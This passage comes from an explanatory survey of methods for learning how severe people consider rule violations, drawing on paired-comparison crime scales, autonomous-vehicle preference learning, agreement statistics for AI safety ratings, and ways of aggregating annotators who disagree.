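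$$P(\tau_1 \text{ judged worse}) = P_1(\text{worse}) + P_1(\text{tie}) \, P_2(\text{worse}).$$

The second criterion matters only to the extent that the first leaves a tie. With a single criterion and a threshold of zero, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, so a researcher can fit both models to the same votes and check whether the extra criterion and the thresholds improve the predictions. The program also learns the criteria themselves, so nobody has to specify beforehand which violations take priority.

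Hüyük and colleagues applied the method to liver transplants in the United States, using records of 3,942 available organs and 4,070 patients on the waiting list in 2019. They counted each choice to give an organ to one patient instead of another as a preference. They described patients by need (how long they would probably survive without a transplant) and benefit (how much longer they would probably live with one). A single reward function traded a day of need for about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference. The two-level model put need first, and no benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days.

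Here, "outweighed" means only that the less needy patient becomes the likelier choice. Past a difference of about 65 days, no benefit is large enough for that, but this boundary is much softer than a strict rule. If the less needy patient's benefit is enormous, the fitted formula gives the needier patient about a 50% chance of winning at 65 days and about 77% at 150 days.

The result also reflects the allocation system more than how people weigh need against benefit. As the team explains, the system offers organs according to how sick patients are, and clinicians then accept or refuse each offer, partly based on whether a better match might come later. A procedure that considers need first and benefit second will produce choices that look like a priority order, regardless of how the people involved would trade one off against the other.

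### Protecting some rules while learning the rest

Another approach fixes which rules the system must respect and learns only how to choose among compliant trajectories. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, write the rules in a formal language that can express conditions over time, such as "always stay out of this region" or "reach the goal within ten seconds". Each rule gets a number that is positive if the trajectory meets it and negative if it doesn't. When a trajectory has to meet two rules, its overall score is

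$$r = \min(w_1 r_1, \; w_2 r_2).$$

The weights are always positive, so they can't make a negative number positive. A trajectory that breaks a required rule therefore scores below one that breaks none, whatever weights are learned from people's choices.

Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, in *A Preference Learning Approach to Develop Safe and Personalizable Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of drivers who prefer to roll through a stop sign. If someone chooses a rolling stop over a full one, no positive weights can reproduce her answer, so the program searches for weights that satisfy as many of her other answers as possible. This is sensible for a car that must always stop, but it discards information about how bad she considers a rolling stop. The team also tested the method with drives that all obeyed the traffic rules, so choices between them give no information about how bad people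 consider violations.

The guarantee doesn't help in a dilemma, because it only separates trajectories that break a rule from trajectories that don't. When both trajectories break a rule, both scores are negative and the ranking depends on the weights. With weights of 1 for the centre line and 5 for pedestrian clearance, trajectory A, which is 1 m over the line, scores −1. Trajectory B, which is 0.5 m short of the required clearance, scores −2.5. A therefore ranks higher, as it does when the weighted violations are added up.

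The two methods differ when a trajectory breaks several rules. A drive that misses the clearance by 0.2 m and goes 0.3 m over the line has a summed cost of 1.3, which makes it worse than A. Under the minimum, it scores −1, the same as A, because only the worst weighted violation counts. People's choices could therefore have a third structure, in which rules trade against each other at fixed rates, as with cost weights, but small violations never add up to a large one. Asking people to choose between a drive with one large violation and a drive with many small ones would help distinguish this structure from addition.

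In the newer work, Karagulle and colleagues take logarithms of the weights, which turns the products into sums and lets standard software search for the weights that fit the most answers. They tested the method on rankings of Formula 1 drivers at Monza. When they left out cars that didn't finish, the method correctly predicted the order of 85% of pairs in the 2025 race, but randomly chosen weights did almost as well on average. Starting position had the most influence on the score, but when they included the cars that dropped out, lap times had the most. As with the additive model, the learned importance of each criterion depends on which comparisons go into the data.

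Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, explain why keeping rules separate from the task can help. Their simulated car is rewarded for holding a target speed and penalized for leaving its lane or getting too close to other cars. If the task changes to pulling over at the side of the road, the same penalty is too strong and the car doesn't pull over. If three vehicles block the road, the penalty is too weak and the car tries to squeeze through to keep its speed. When the driving rules are constraints instead of penalties, the car pulls over in the first case and stops in the second without retuning.

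Their constraint is a weighted sum of features that must stay below a limit, so the rules trade off against each other at fixed rates but take strict priority over the task. If the car is going too fast to stop, there may be no option that satisfies the constraint, and the method then has no solution. One could choose the option that exceeds the limit by the least, but that choice depends on the constraint's weights, which have to be right even for violations the car was never supposed to commit.

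## How far annotators agree on severity

Most of the fits described so far pool many people's answers into one severity scale. How well that scale describes each person depends on how consistent the answers are. Consistency can mean several things, and each needs its own measure.

| What one compares | Measure |
|---|---|
| One person's choices with each other | Number of circular triads |
| One person's answers to the same pair on different days | Share of repeats with the same answer |
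| Different people's answers about the same item | Percentage agreement, or a coefficient that corrects for chance |
| Severity scales from different groups | Rank correlation and linear correlation |

Annotators can each judge severity consistently and still disagree with one another. Two groups can also rank violations in the same order but differ greatly on how much worse one violation is than the next.

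Suppose one group assigns costs of 1, 2 and 10 to a drift over the centre line, a close pass and a collision with a parked car, and a second group assigns 1, 9 and 10. The rank correlation between the two sets of costs is 1, but the groups can still prefer different options. If a car must choose between a certain close pass and an even chance of the drift or the collision, the gamble has an average cost of 5.5 for both groups. The first group therefore prefers the close pass, and the second prefers the gamble.

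The linear correlation between these two scales is only 0.66, so it does reflect the difference between them. But as with the disability weights, shifting or stretching a whole scale would not change the correlation.

### One person's choices with each other

A *circular triad* is a cycle of three violations, each judged worse than the next. Someone who compares every pair among $n$ violations can produce at most $(n^3 - 4n)/24$ circular triads if $n$ is even. The coefficient of consistence is

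$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{d}{d_{max}},$$

where $d$ is the number of circular triads and $d_{max}$ is the maximum. With ten violations the maximum is 40, and a person who answers at random produces 30 on average, which gives a coefficient of 0.25.

Trynes (1993), in *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons*, asked 78 New Zealanders to judge which crime was more severe in all 45 pairs of ten crimes, ranging from murder to possession and use of cannabis. About half were university students and the rest were army personnel. Seventy-four people had a coefficient of consistency above 0.95, which allows at most one circular triad (judging A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A). Trynes excluded one person, who scored below 0.80, from the scale.

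Only about half of the participants were that consistent in an earlier study, Coombs (1967), *Thurstone's Measurement of Social Values Revisited Forty Years Later*. Trynes suggests the results differed because her list of crimes was half as long and her instructions told people to be consistent and showed them how. Her participants could also go back and change answers that didn't fit. Her result therefore shows that people can order ten crimes coherently when they try, but it doesn't show how coherent their first reactions are.

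The list also made it easy for participants to be consistent. All of them agreed on 16 of the 45 pairs, and at least 95% agreed on 28. People can judge murder to be worse than cannabis use without a carefully worked-out scale. A harder test would use violations that people find close in severity, because they are likely to rank those in a cycle, with A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A.

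Trynes also had to treat the unanimous pairs as missing data, because they imply infinite gaps on the scale. As a result, the distance between murder and rape depended on a single comparison, in which seven of 77 people called rape worse. If three of those seven had answered differently, the gap would have grown from 1.3 units to 1.6. Counting circular triads can't detect this weakness, because it measures only whether one person's judgements form a consistent order.

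### The same person on another day

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions of 60 questions each over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. The larger of their two studies recruited 82 people, and the team analysed the 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

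The team measured stability as the share of repeats on which a person gave their more frequent answer, so it can range from 50% to 100%. Average stability was at least 99% on the three pairs where nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and between 86% and 88% on the three contested pairs. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs, and some chose each patient equally often on a contested pair.

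For one of the contested pairs, stability averaged 86.4%, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points between people. Even so, two answers from the same person would differ about 19% of the time if people's answers on different occasions are independent.

The same pair shows that pooled votes can mislead. Overall, 53% of answers favoured one patient and 47% the other, so a fit to the pooled votes would put the patients almost level. If everyone had been wavering between the two, each person's stability would have been only about 60%. It was 86%, so most people had a fairly firm opinion, and the near-tie came mainly from opposite opinions cancelling out. Repeating questions therefore separates individual wavering from disagreement between people, which were mixed together in Thurstone's data.

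The Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will waver most when two options are close in value. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by fitting a separate set of weights to each person's answers. On the contested pairs, people answered more consistently when their own weights placed the two patients further apart in value, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The fit included the answers to the repeated pairs, which may have inflated this correlation. Carelessness seems unlikely to explain the changes, since people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On the pair with the near-tie, they averaged 13.7 seconds for those answers and 9.1 seconds for the others.

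The team also fitted a logistic regression to each session and compared the predictions on every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 82.7% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 77.7%. The gap is small partly because the single-session models had only about 60 answers to learn from, while the models used to compare different people had all of their sessions. Even a simulated person who followed the same rule every time reached only 89.3% agreement between sessions. Small samples therefore explain more than half of the shortfall from perfect agreement between a person's sessions, and the rest comes from people changing how they chose.

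Two weeks is a short time, and about a third of the recruits gave too few answers to be included. The result still fits earlier work on sacrificial dilemmas, where the choice is whether to let some people die to save others. According to Boerstler and colleagues, 8% to 20% of participants in that work changed their verdict when asked again. These are all choices about whom to save or help, so judgements about rule-breaking drives could be more or less stable.

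Surveys about how machines should behave seldom ask the same person the same question twice. In the Moral Machine experiment (Awad et al., 2018), visitors to a website chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Some preferences, such as saving the young over the old, were stronger in some countries than in others. Without repeated questions, we can't tell whether a weak preference in a country means that people there were unsure or that they disagreed with each other. The dilemmas also mostly vary who gets hurt, so the answers are better evidence of whose life people would save than of how bad they think it is to break a particular rule.

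### Thurstone's offences over seventy years

The longest record of agreement between groups comes from repeats of Thurstone's study of 19 offences. Coombs repeated it with American students in the 1960s. According to Trynes, he found broadly the same order, but the students judged property crimes and crimes against the person to be more serious relative to sex crimes than Thurstone's participants had. Rape was an exception to this shift, though it moved from first place to second.

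Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave Thurstone's original 171 pairs and definitions to 260 college students about 70 years later. The correlation between the old and new scale values was 0.51. Stone calls the similarity remarkable and concludes that the ranking had not changed substantially.

The correlation of 0.51 doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A linear prediction from the old values accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the new ones (0.51² ≈ 0.26). The estimate is also imprecise because there are only 19 offences. If we treat them as a sample of possible offences, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.78. There is probably some continuity, but the data are consistent with anything from almost none to quite a lot.

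Bootlegging was the one clear outlier. It had become much less serious relative to the other offences, which makes sense because selling alcohol was illegal across the United States in 1927. Seduction had also fallen, and vagrancy lay slightly off the general trend, although it was the mildest offence in both surveys. Homicide had replaced rape as the most serious offence.

Stone also showed the results from 1927, the 1960s and the 1990s on 0-to-100 scales, which makes the relative positions of the offences easy to compare. But this rescaling removes any difference between the periods in the distance from vagrancy to the worst crime, so the comparison can't show whether students had come to agree more or less with each other overall.

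In *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, Borg (1988) had 80 students compare every pair of ten offences twice, first by choosing the more serious one and then by giving a ratio for how much more serious it was. The ratios correlated very highly with the proportions of students who chose each offence. Students agreed most on the pairs they judged furthest apart, which is some of the best support for the central idea behind paired-comparison scales.

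However, the agreement held for averages but often not for individuals. Borg found that 69% of the averaged data combined distinct subgroups of people, who sorted the offences into sets that they couldn't compare in seriousness. Someone who considers theft and assault incomparable has no relative weighting of the two, even if the average over 80 people implies one. Borg therefore concluded that Thurstone's and Coombs's scales describe a regularity of populations.

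The wording of the list can also undermine a comparison over decades. In Borg's preliminary tests, many students had only a vague idea of what libel, forgery and counterfeiting were, and his participants didn't regard adultery as a crime. An offence may therefore move on the scale because people understand its name differently, even if their view of the act hasn't changed.

### Students, soldiers and judges

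In the New Zealand study, Trynes questioned students and army personnel at the same time, choosing these groups because she expected them to think differently. Yet both groups ranked all ten crimes in the same order. Their scale values have a linear correlation of about 0.997, so the relative gaps between crimes were also very similar.

The students' scale ran from 0 for cannabis to 6.4 for murder, and the soldiers' scale ran to 5.7. Trynes takes the longer scale as a sign that the students agreed more with each other, since each scale's unit is the spread of that group's own judgements. A group that agrees more closely gets a longer scale even if its members consider murder no worse than others do, so her other suggestion, that the students saw the crimes as relatively more serious, doesn't follow.

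The scale's length also depends on the data the method has to leave out. The scale for everyone together ran only to 5.4, shorter than the scale for either group, which is odd if the two groups share much the same opinions. This may be because the method drops unanimous pairs, and those pairs differed between the three calculations.

Despite the correlation of 0.997, some gaps between crimes differed considerably between the two groups. The students placed kidnapping 0.48 units above aggravated assault, while the soldiers placed it 0.18 units above. With about 40 people per group, this difference could well be chance, but the correlation depends mostly on the distance from cannabis to murder, so it gives little information about two crimes in the middle.

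Men and women also gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.964. They differed on the order of three crimes of middling seriousness. From most to least serious, women ranked them aggravated assault, kidnapping, arson, and men ranked them kidnapping, arson, aggravated assault. When comparing rape and murder directly, six women (15%) and one man (3%) called rape worse, which is weak evidence of a difference.

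Trynes then compared the participants' ranking with New Zealand law. The correlation was 0.976 with the average prison sentences courts imposed in 1990, but only 0.740 with the maximum sentences set by statute. One reason for the lower figure is that the statutory ranking placed rape, manslaughter, kidnapping and arson equally, while the participants placed rape well above arson. These correlations use only rank order, so they don't show whether the gaps between sentences match the gaps in severity that the public sees.

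The ranking also agreed closely with an earlier survey in Christchurch, New Zealand, which asked 115 people to assign a number to the seriousness of each crime. The rank correlation was 0.989 for the eight crimes in both studies. This is good evidence that the order doesn't depend much on the method, but it doesn't show whether the two methods give the same gaps in seriousness between crimes.

In a second experiment, 51 people judged one- or two-sentence descriptions of a mild and a serious version of each crime. Trynes varied the amount of physical or economic harm, and the crimes' positions on the scale changed with it. People's agreement about the word "theft" therefore doesn't tell us where they would place a particular theft.

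### Scales from the order of offending

In *Developmental Approach for Measuring the Severity of Crimes*, Ramchand, MacDonald and colleagues (2009) estimated severity without asking anyone to judge it, by applying the Bradley-Terry model to the order in which young offenders committed different crimes. They assumed that young people usually progress from less severe offences to more severe ones, so they treated the later of two offences as the more severe.

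In two samples of American youths, violent crimes tended to have higher severity estimates than property and drug offences. The team reports that the estimates correspond well to public rankings. Drug dealing was an exception, with a lower severity estimate than in surveys of public opinion.

The two scales agree on the order of offences, but the gaps between offences don't mean the same thing on each scale. A large gap on the developmental scale means that one offence nearly always comes before the other. Opportunity can produce such a gap as well as severity, because a teenager may have the chance to shoplift years before the chance to deal drugs. The samples also covered only part of the participants' youth, so they may have missed the earliest offences.

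Researchers have hardly measured public perceptions of crime seriousness in recent years, as Visschers and Paoli (2025) note in *A Comparison of Public and Police Perceptions of the Seriousness of Crime*, so there is little recent evidence to compare with these scales. *Measuring the public's perceptions of crime seriousness* (2025) develops a new scale and argues that past work concentrated on harm and wrongfulness, often neglecting intent. Shao and Crano (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Crime Severity*, built a new Thurstone scale from 227 people's judgements of nine offences taken from official US crime statistics. Nine offences require only 36 comparisons, but they leave out many of the acts on Thurstone's list, so the new scale can only partly extend his record.

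### Different people, the same unsafe answer

Developers of language models usually ask people to rate or label unsafe answers, and then report how far the raters agree. Percentage agreement is the simplest measure, but it can be high by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected if the two raters assigned their labels independently. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

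*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) studied model answers that might harm people with disabilities. Four annotators with lived experience of disability labelled 525 answers as harmful or safe, with two annotators per answer. They agreed on 73% of the answers, but the average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.31. About a quarter of the labels were "harmful", and two people labelling at random at that rate would agree about 61% of the time.

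The annotators also rated the harmfulness of the 175 prompts from 1 to 5. Kim and colleagues measured agreement on these ratings with *Krippendorff's alpha*, a coefficient for any number of raters that compares observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Alpha was 0.63 for harmfulness and between 0.43 and 0.56 for three aspects of severity (urgency, legal consequences and harm to the person). The annotators used the scale very differently, with median harmfulness ratings ranging from 2 to 4, but Kim and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.99 between the annotators' orderings of the harm categories.

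The annotators thus seem to have ranked the categories in the same order but disagreed about how severe each one was, much like the two groups with different penalties for a close pass. The correlation of 0.99 is a little puzzling, though, because the team also found that each annotator's highest-rated categories matched their own disability experience. With only four annotators, we can't infer much about disabled people in general from either finding.

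Annotators also often disagreed on whether a harm had occurred, even when they considered that kind of harm serious. Prompts about *erasure*, which means ignoring a disability where it is relevant, had the highest average harmfulness rating, at 4.55 out of 5. But agreement on whether a model's answer was harmful in this category was low, with a kappa of 0.18. A fitted penalty for erasure would apply only after someone had decided whether it had occurred.

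### When one coefficient is high and another is low

Agreement coefficients also depend on how varied the rated answers are. Suppose two people label 100 answers from a cautious model. Both call 90 of them safe, and each calls five answers harmful that the other calls safe. They agree on 90% of the answers, but their kappa is −0.05, because two people who each call 95% of answers safe would agree on 90.5% by chance.

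Gwet's AC1, another coefficient, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.89 for the same labels. AC1 is high because the two people nearly always gave the same label, while kappa is low because they never agreed on which answers were harmful. A researcher who wants to learn how bad each violation is needs people who can tell bad answers from worse ones, and a high AC1 on mostly safe answers is little evidence that they can.

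*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) shows this problem in ratings of eight model releases on a five-point harmfulness scale. AC2, the version of the coefficient for graded ratings, was high, while alpha was low. Most disagreements were between neighbouring points, and AC2 gives partial credit for those. The paper concludes that the annotators largely shared an interpretation of harm, which is plausible for the order of the ratings. But a one-point disagreement can matter a lot if "very harmful" is ten times as bad as "moderately harmful".

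An earlier study, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), used 17 raters and the same kind of scale. Alpha was 0.80 overall, but ranged from 0.53 for answers from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.82 for GPT-4o. More than half of the disagreements on Claude's answers were about whether to label an answer a standard refusal or harmless, so we can't conclude from the lower alpha that raters disagreed more about how bad Claude's harmful answers were.

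### Weak agreement and a reliable average

Agreement can be much lower when all the material is harmful. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) examined 9,553 Instagram comments that five annotators had graded for cyberbullying. All five chose the same severity level for only 392 comments, or 4.1%. Across the three severity levels, alpha was 0.19. A set of harmful comments is closer to a dilemma, where both trajectories break a rule, than a mixture of safe and unsafe answers is.

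*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.24 for a dataset of conversations with an average of 123 safety ratings each. Annotators' demographics only weakly predicted their ratings. For a larger dataset of toxic comments, alpha was similar, at 0.27, but demographics, especially age, predicted ratings better. Similar levels of disagreement can therefore come mostly from differences between individuals or partly from differences between groups.

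Low agreement between individuals doesn't make their average unreliable. If we treat alpha as the reliability of a single rating, the reliability of the average of $k$ ratings is

$$\frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}.$$

With 123 ratings and an alpha of 0.24, the reliability of the average rating is about 0.97, so a second crowd of the same size drawn from the same population would give nearly the same averages. With five ratings and an alpha of 0.19, the reliability is only 0.54. Averages over many people can be reliable even when individuals disagree, which also explains how Thurstone's method can produce an orderly scale. However, a crowd with a different mix of people may give different averages.

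### Whether groups use the rating scale alike

A group of raters can separate grave violations from mild ones and still use the scores in between differently from other groups. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to detect this. In its main dataset, raters scored AI-generated images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). The researchers grouped the raters by ethnicity, age and gender. Trained experts had also labelled each image as safe or unsafe according to written guidelines.

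For each group and each rating, the team calculated the proportion of images that the experts considered unsafe. If the experts considered 20% of a group's 1s unsafe, 50% of its 2s and 80% of its 3s, a higher rating from that group indicates a greater chance of a real violation. If the proportions are instead 50%, 48% and 51%, knowing whether the group gave an image a 1 or a 3 barely helps predict the experts' verdict, even if the group reliably gives clearly safe images a 0 and clearly unsafe ones a 4.

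Groups of Latinx and East Asian raters did worst on this measure (p < 0.05). For East Asian raters as a whole, the proportion of unsafe images didn't rise consistently as the rating went from 1 to 3. Yet these groups distinguished safe images from unsafe ones about as well as the others. Kendall's tau, a common rank correlation, closely followed how well a group made this distinction but reflected little of the differences in the middle of the scale.

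Those raters may have had different views about what makes an image harmful, and the experts' guidelines may not have captured those views, so the result doesn't show that the raters were careless. The experts also gave only yes-or-no labels, so a higher proportion of unsafe images at some rating doesn't show how much more severe those images were. The method can test whether higher ratings go with more violations, but not whether two groups agree on how much more severe a 3 is than a 2.

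Mishra and colleagues then compared each group's ratings with those of everyone outside the group, instead of with the experts' labels. Groups of Black raters now scored lowest on both the graded measure and the broad distinction. The team suggests that the crowd's judgement may not reflect how historically marginalised groups perceive harm, and that the experts' guidelines may have covered this better. The team again used the crowd's judgement as the reference for a second dataset of 107,620 online comments. Groups to whom religion was important matched it less closely in their graded ratings, and groups aged 18 to 24 matched it most closely overall.

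Which group appears to be the outlier therefore depends on whose judgement serves as the reference. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measure to exclude groups with low scores, and recommend looking at the images or comments on which a group differs. A group could score low because its members use the rating scale differently or because they see a harm that the other annotators overlook, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

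## Combining annotators whose scales differ

Suppose 60% of annotators are certain that violation A is far worse than violation B, and the other 40% are just as certain of the reverse. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their pooled votes puts A above B by $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ log-odds units. Anyone who reads the fitted scale will conclude that the two violations are almost equally bad, even though every annotator thinks one is far worse than the other.

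Pukdee and colleagues show that the fit only matches the share of votes on each pair, so two opposed camps can produce the same scale as a crowd that leans slightly towards A. A car that uses this scale will treat A and B as almost equally bad, so a slightly longer delay could decide which one it commits, even though every annotator would say that the choice matters a great deal.

Thurstone called the pooling of his students' answers "a weak point in the argument". He had to assume that opinions about each offence cluster around a group average, with extreme views rarer than moderate ones. He thought this reasonable for two reasons. If opinions were spread evenly over a range, plotting the proportions for one offence against those for another would give a straight line, and his plots didn't. The finished scale also reproduced the votes fairly well.

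Neither reason rules out that annotators are split into two camps. Suppose 60% of people firmly rank three violations A, B, C from worst to mildest, and the other 40% firmly rank them C, B, A. The majority then wins 60% of the votes on every pair. The best single scale predicts 57% for A against B, 57% for B against C, and 63% for A against C. These predictions miss by about three points, while some of Thurstone's missed by eight or nine.

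### When a minority considers a violation grave

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who gave each answer. They prove that with unlimited answers, spread evenly over all pairs, a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks options by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. For a list of $n$ violations, it is

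$$B(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y} P(x \text{ judged worse than } y).$$

If each annotator always answers from a fixed ranking, she adds more to a violation's count the more of the other listed violations she considers milder. How much milder she considers them doesn't affect the count.

Suppose that, in a list of ten violations, everyone considers four milder than violation Y. Most people (80%) consider only two milder than violation X, but the other 20% consider X the worst. On average, people place $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 9 = 3.4$ violations below X and 4 below Y, so the pooled model ranks Y as worse.

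The mean cost can give the opposite order. Suppose everyone assigns Y a cost of 5 and the majority assigns X a cost of 3. If the minority assigns X a cost of 100, its mean cost is 22.4, far above Y's. If the minority assigns it 10, the mean is 4.4, below Y's. The minority gives the same answers in both cases because it ranks X as the most costly either way. This illustrates another result of Siththaranjan and colleagues, that no method can always recover the order of the mean values from such comparisons, however many it has.

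The pooled order matches the order of the means if people's differences of opinion are independent across options and equally wide for each. The two orders can differ when people disagree much more about some violations than about others, as they do about X. In a hypothetical example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot for college applicants learns to leave out a grant for poor students because most of its users are wealthy and find the information slightly annoying. They also warn that a system that follows the most extreme preferences could end up serving a few fanatics.

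Borda counts also give people a reason to misreport. If the minority falsely claims that Y is the mildest violation on the list, Y's average drops from 4 to 3.2, so X ranks as worse than Y.

### Fitting people separately

The smallest change to the pooled model is to give each annotator $a$ a separate noise parameter while everyone shares one set of costs:

$$P(a \text{ judges } \tau_1 \text{ worse}) = \sigma\big(\beta_a (C(\tau_1) - C(\tau_2))\big).$$

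An annotator who clicks at random gets a $\beta_a$ near zero and has almost no influence on the costs. Fitting $\beta_a$ adds only one parameter per annotator, so it doesn't need many answers. If the scale is known and the trajectories in each pair are 2 units apart, 14 answers are enough to estimate a noise parameter $\beta_a$ of 1 with a standard error of about 0.4.

But the formula can't represent a person who disagrees. In the 60/40 example, if negative values aren't allowed, the best fit gives the majority a very high noise parameter and the minority a value of zero. The scale then reflects only the majority's choices, and the model treats the other 40% as careless. Repeating questions, as Boerstler and colleagues did, would expose the error.

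To represent disagreement, a model needs separate cost weights for each person. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, fitted separate weights for 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. They described each outcome by 23 features, such as how many people would die and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The average visitor made only about 14 comparisons, fewer than the number of weights. In a simulation with ten features and 20 voters, the group's decision under the fitted weights matched its decision under the true weights 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100.

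A *hierarchical model* makes do with fewer answers by assuming that personal weights scatter around a group mean $\mu$, usually in a bell curve. For a single weight, the estimate is approximately

$$\hat w_a = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,\tilde w_a + \frac{e^2}{s^2+e^2}\,\mu,$$

where $\tilde w_a$ is the estimate from her answers alone, $e$ is its standard error, and $s$ is the spread between people. If $e$ is twice as large as $s$, her own answers determine only 20% of the result. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, later work on the Moral Machine data used a common distribution of this kind and predicted people's choices more accurately. When a person has given only a few answers, though, the model can't tell an unusual opinion from a couple of mistakes.

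The bell curve also fits poorly when annotators split into opposing camps. If 60% of people put A 3 units above B and 40% put it 3 units below, the group mean is 0.6, which matches nobody's view. If a member of the minority has answered few questions, the model pulls their estimate towards that mean. The researcher can at least tell from the fitted spread, about 2.9 units, that the mean describes hardly anyone.

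A *mixture model* replaces the bell curve with a few groups of annotators, each with its own costs. The program starts with a guess at each group's costs and uses each annotator's answers to calculate how likely that person is to belong to each group. It then refits the costs, using those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

This requires at least two answers from each person and a record of who gave them. If everyone judges the pair A and B twice, people in two firm camps always repeat their answer, while people who all lean 60/40 repeat it only 52% of the time. Groups that differ less take more answers to tell apart. If one group calls A worse 60% of the time and the other 40%, it takes roughly 40 answers on such pairs to be 95% sure which group a person belongs to. The researcher also has to choose the number of groups. A good fit with two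 groups doesn't prove that people form two camps, because two groups can also approximate a continuous range of opinion.

Datasets often don't record which annotator gave which answer. For such datasets, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of values for each option. The simpler of their two versions uses Thurstone's formula with a separate average and spread for each option. The other assigns probabilities to a series of fixed values, so it can represent two disagreeing groups of annotators as two peaks.

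This method needs only one answer per person, but the spreads have to be estimated from comparisons with other violations, because a 60% vote on a single pair fits both a gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 and a gap of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. Even with many pairs, the spread mixes disagreement between people with each person's wavering, as Thurstone's did, and with different readings of the question. The formula also assumes that opinions about the two options vary independently, which is false in the 60/40 example because the people who consider A grave are the same people who consider B mild.

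The team tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot answers. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The team measured the share of variation in value explained by the answers themselves rather than by hidden context. With the simpler version of the method, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons, and 0.53 for both together. The lower share for the combined data revealed the mixture, even though the program had no record of which question each comparison came from.

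The distributions also allow a pessimistic score, which rates each answer by the bottom 1% of its estimated values. On prompts written to trick a chatbot, the ordinary pooled model ranked the harmful reply above the safe one in 25.1% of cases, compared with 13.4% for the pessimistic score from the second version. Ranking by the same distributions without the pessimism gave 32.1%, so the improvement came from the pessimism and not from the distributions alone.

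### Whose costs the car should use

Even if a researcher knew exactly how severe each person considers every violation, the car would still have to make one choice. Noothigattu and colleagues average the weights. The best argument for the mean is that it reflects how strongly people feel. In the list of ten violations, 20% of people were enough to raise the mean severity of X from 3 to 22.4.

Averaging annotators' weights makes sense only if one person's unit equals another's, and choices can't establish that. Suppose Ann considers a metre of missing clearance five times as bad as a metre over the centre line, and Ben considers the line violation five times as bad. If we set each person's line weight to 1, their clearance weights are 5 and 0.2, with a mean of 2.6, so missing clearance comes out worse. If we set each clearance weight to 1 instead, the mean line weight is 2.6, and crossing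 the line comes out worse. Expressing both weights in seconds of delay doesn't solve this, since Ann may mind delay more than Ben does. Averaging the fitted weights without rescaling them doesn't solve it either, because the model of Noothigattu and colleagues gives everyone the same amount of noise, so people who answer more consistently get larger weights and therefore more influence on the mean.

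Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyze averaging in a model with two groups whose members agree among themselves. They represent each group's weights as a vector and scale the two vectors to equal length. Even when everyone reports honestly, the averaged weights give the minority's preferred answer in a smaller fraction of disputed cases than the minority's share of the population. The shortfall grows with the angle between the vectors. Cost weights are never negative, so the angle can't exceed 90 degrees, and at that angle a 30% minority gets its preferred answer in about 26% of disputed cases.

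Annotators who answer strategically are a bigger worry. The majority can always misstate its weights so that the average exactly matches its true view, and whenever the model has a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. But the model lets people report weights directly, and faking them through dozens of paired choices would be harder.

The median is less vulnerable to exaggeration. Someone whose weight for a violation is already above the median can't raise the median by reporting an even higher one. But a minority can lose all its influence. Feffer and colleagues point out that with two groups, the median taken weight by weight is the majority's view, even if everyone is honest. The median also doesn't solve the problem of units, because rescaling one person's weights can change which value is in the middle.

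A vote on each dilemma needs no common unit. The software calculates which trajectory each person would consider worse, and the majority decides. Noothigattu and colleagues wanted such a vote but thought a car would have no time to run a million people's models, so they used the average weights as a shortcut. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the shortcut agreed with an estimate of the full vote 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging instead of voting therefore hardly changed the results there, though the team couldn't check either method against what the visitors would have chosen. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the approach to a definition of "better" based on majorities and finds that many well-known voting rules behave well under it, but leaves open how to prevent manipulation.

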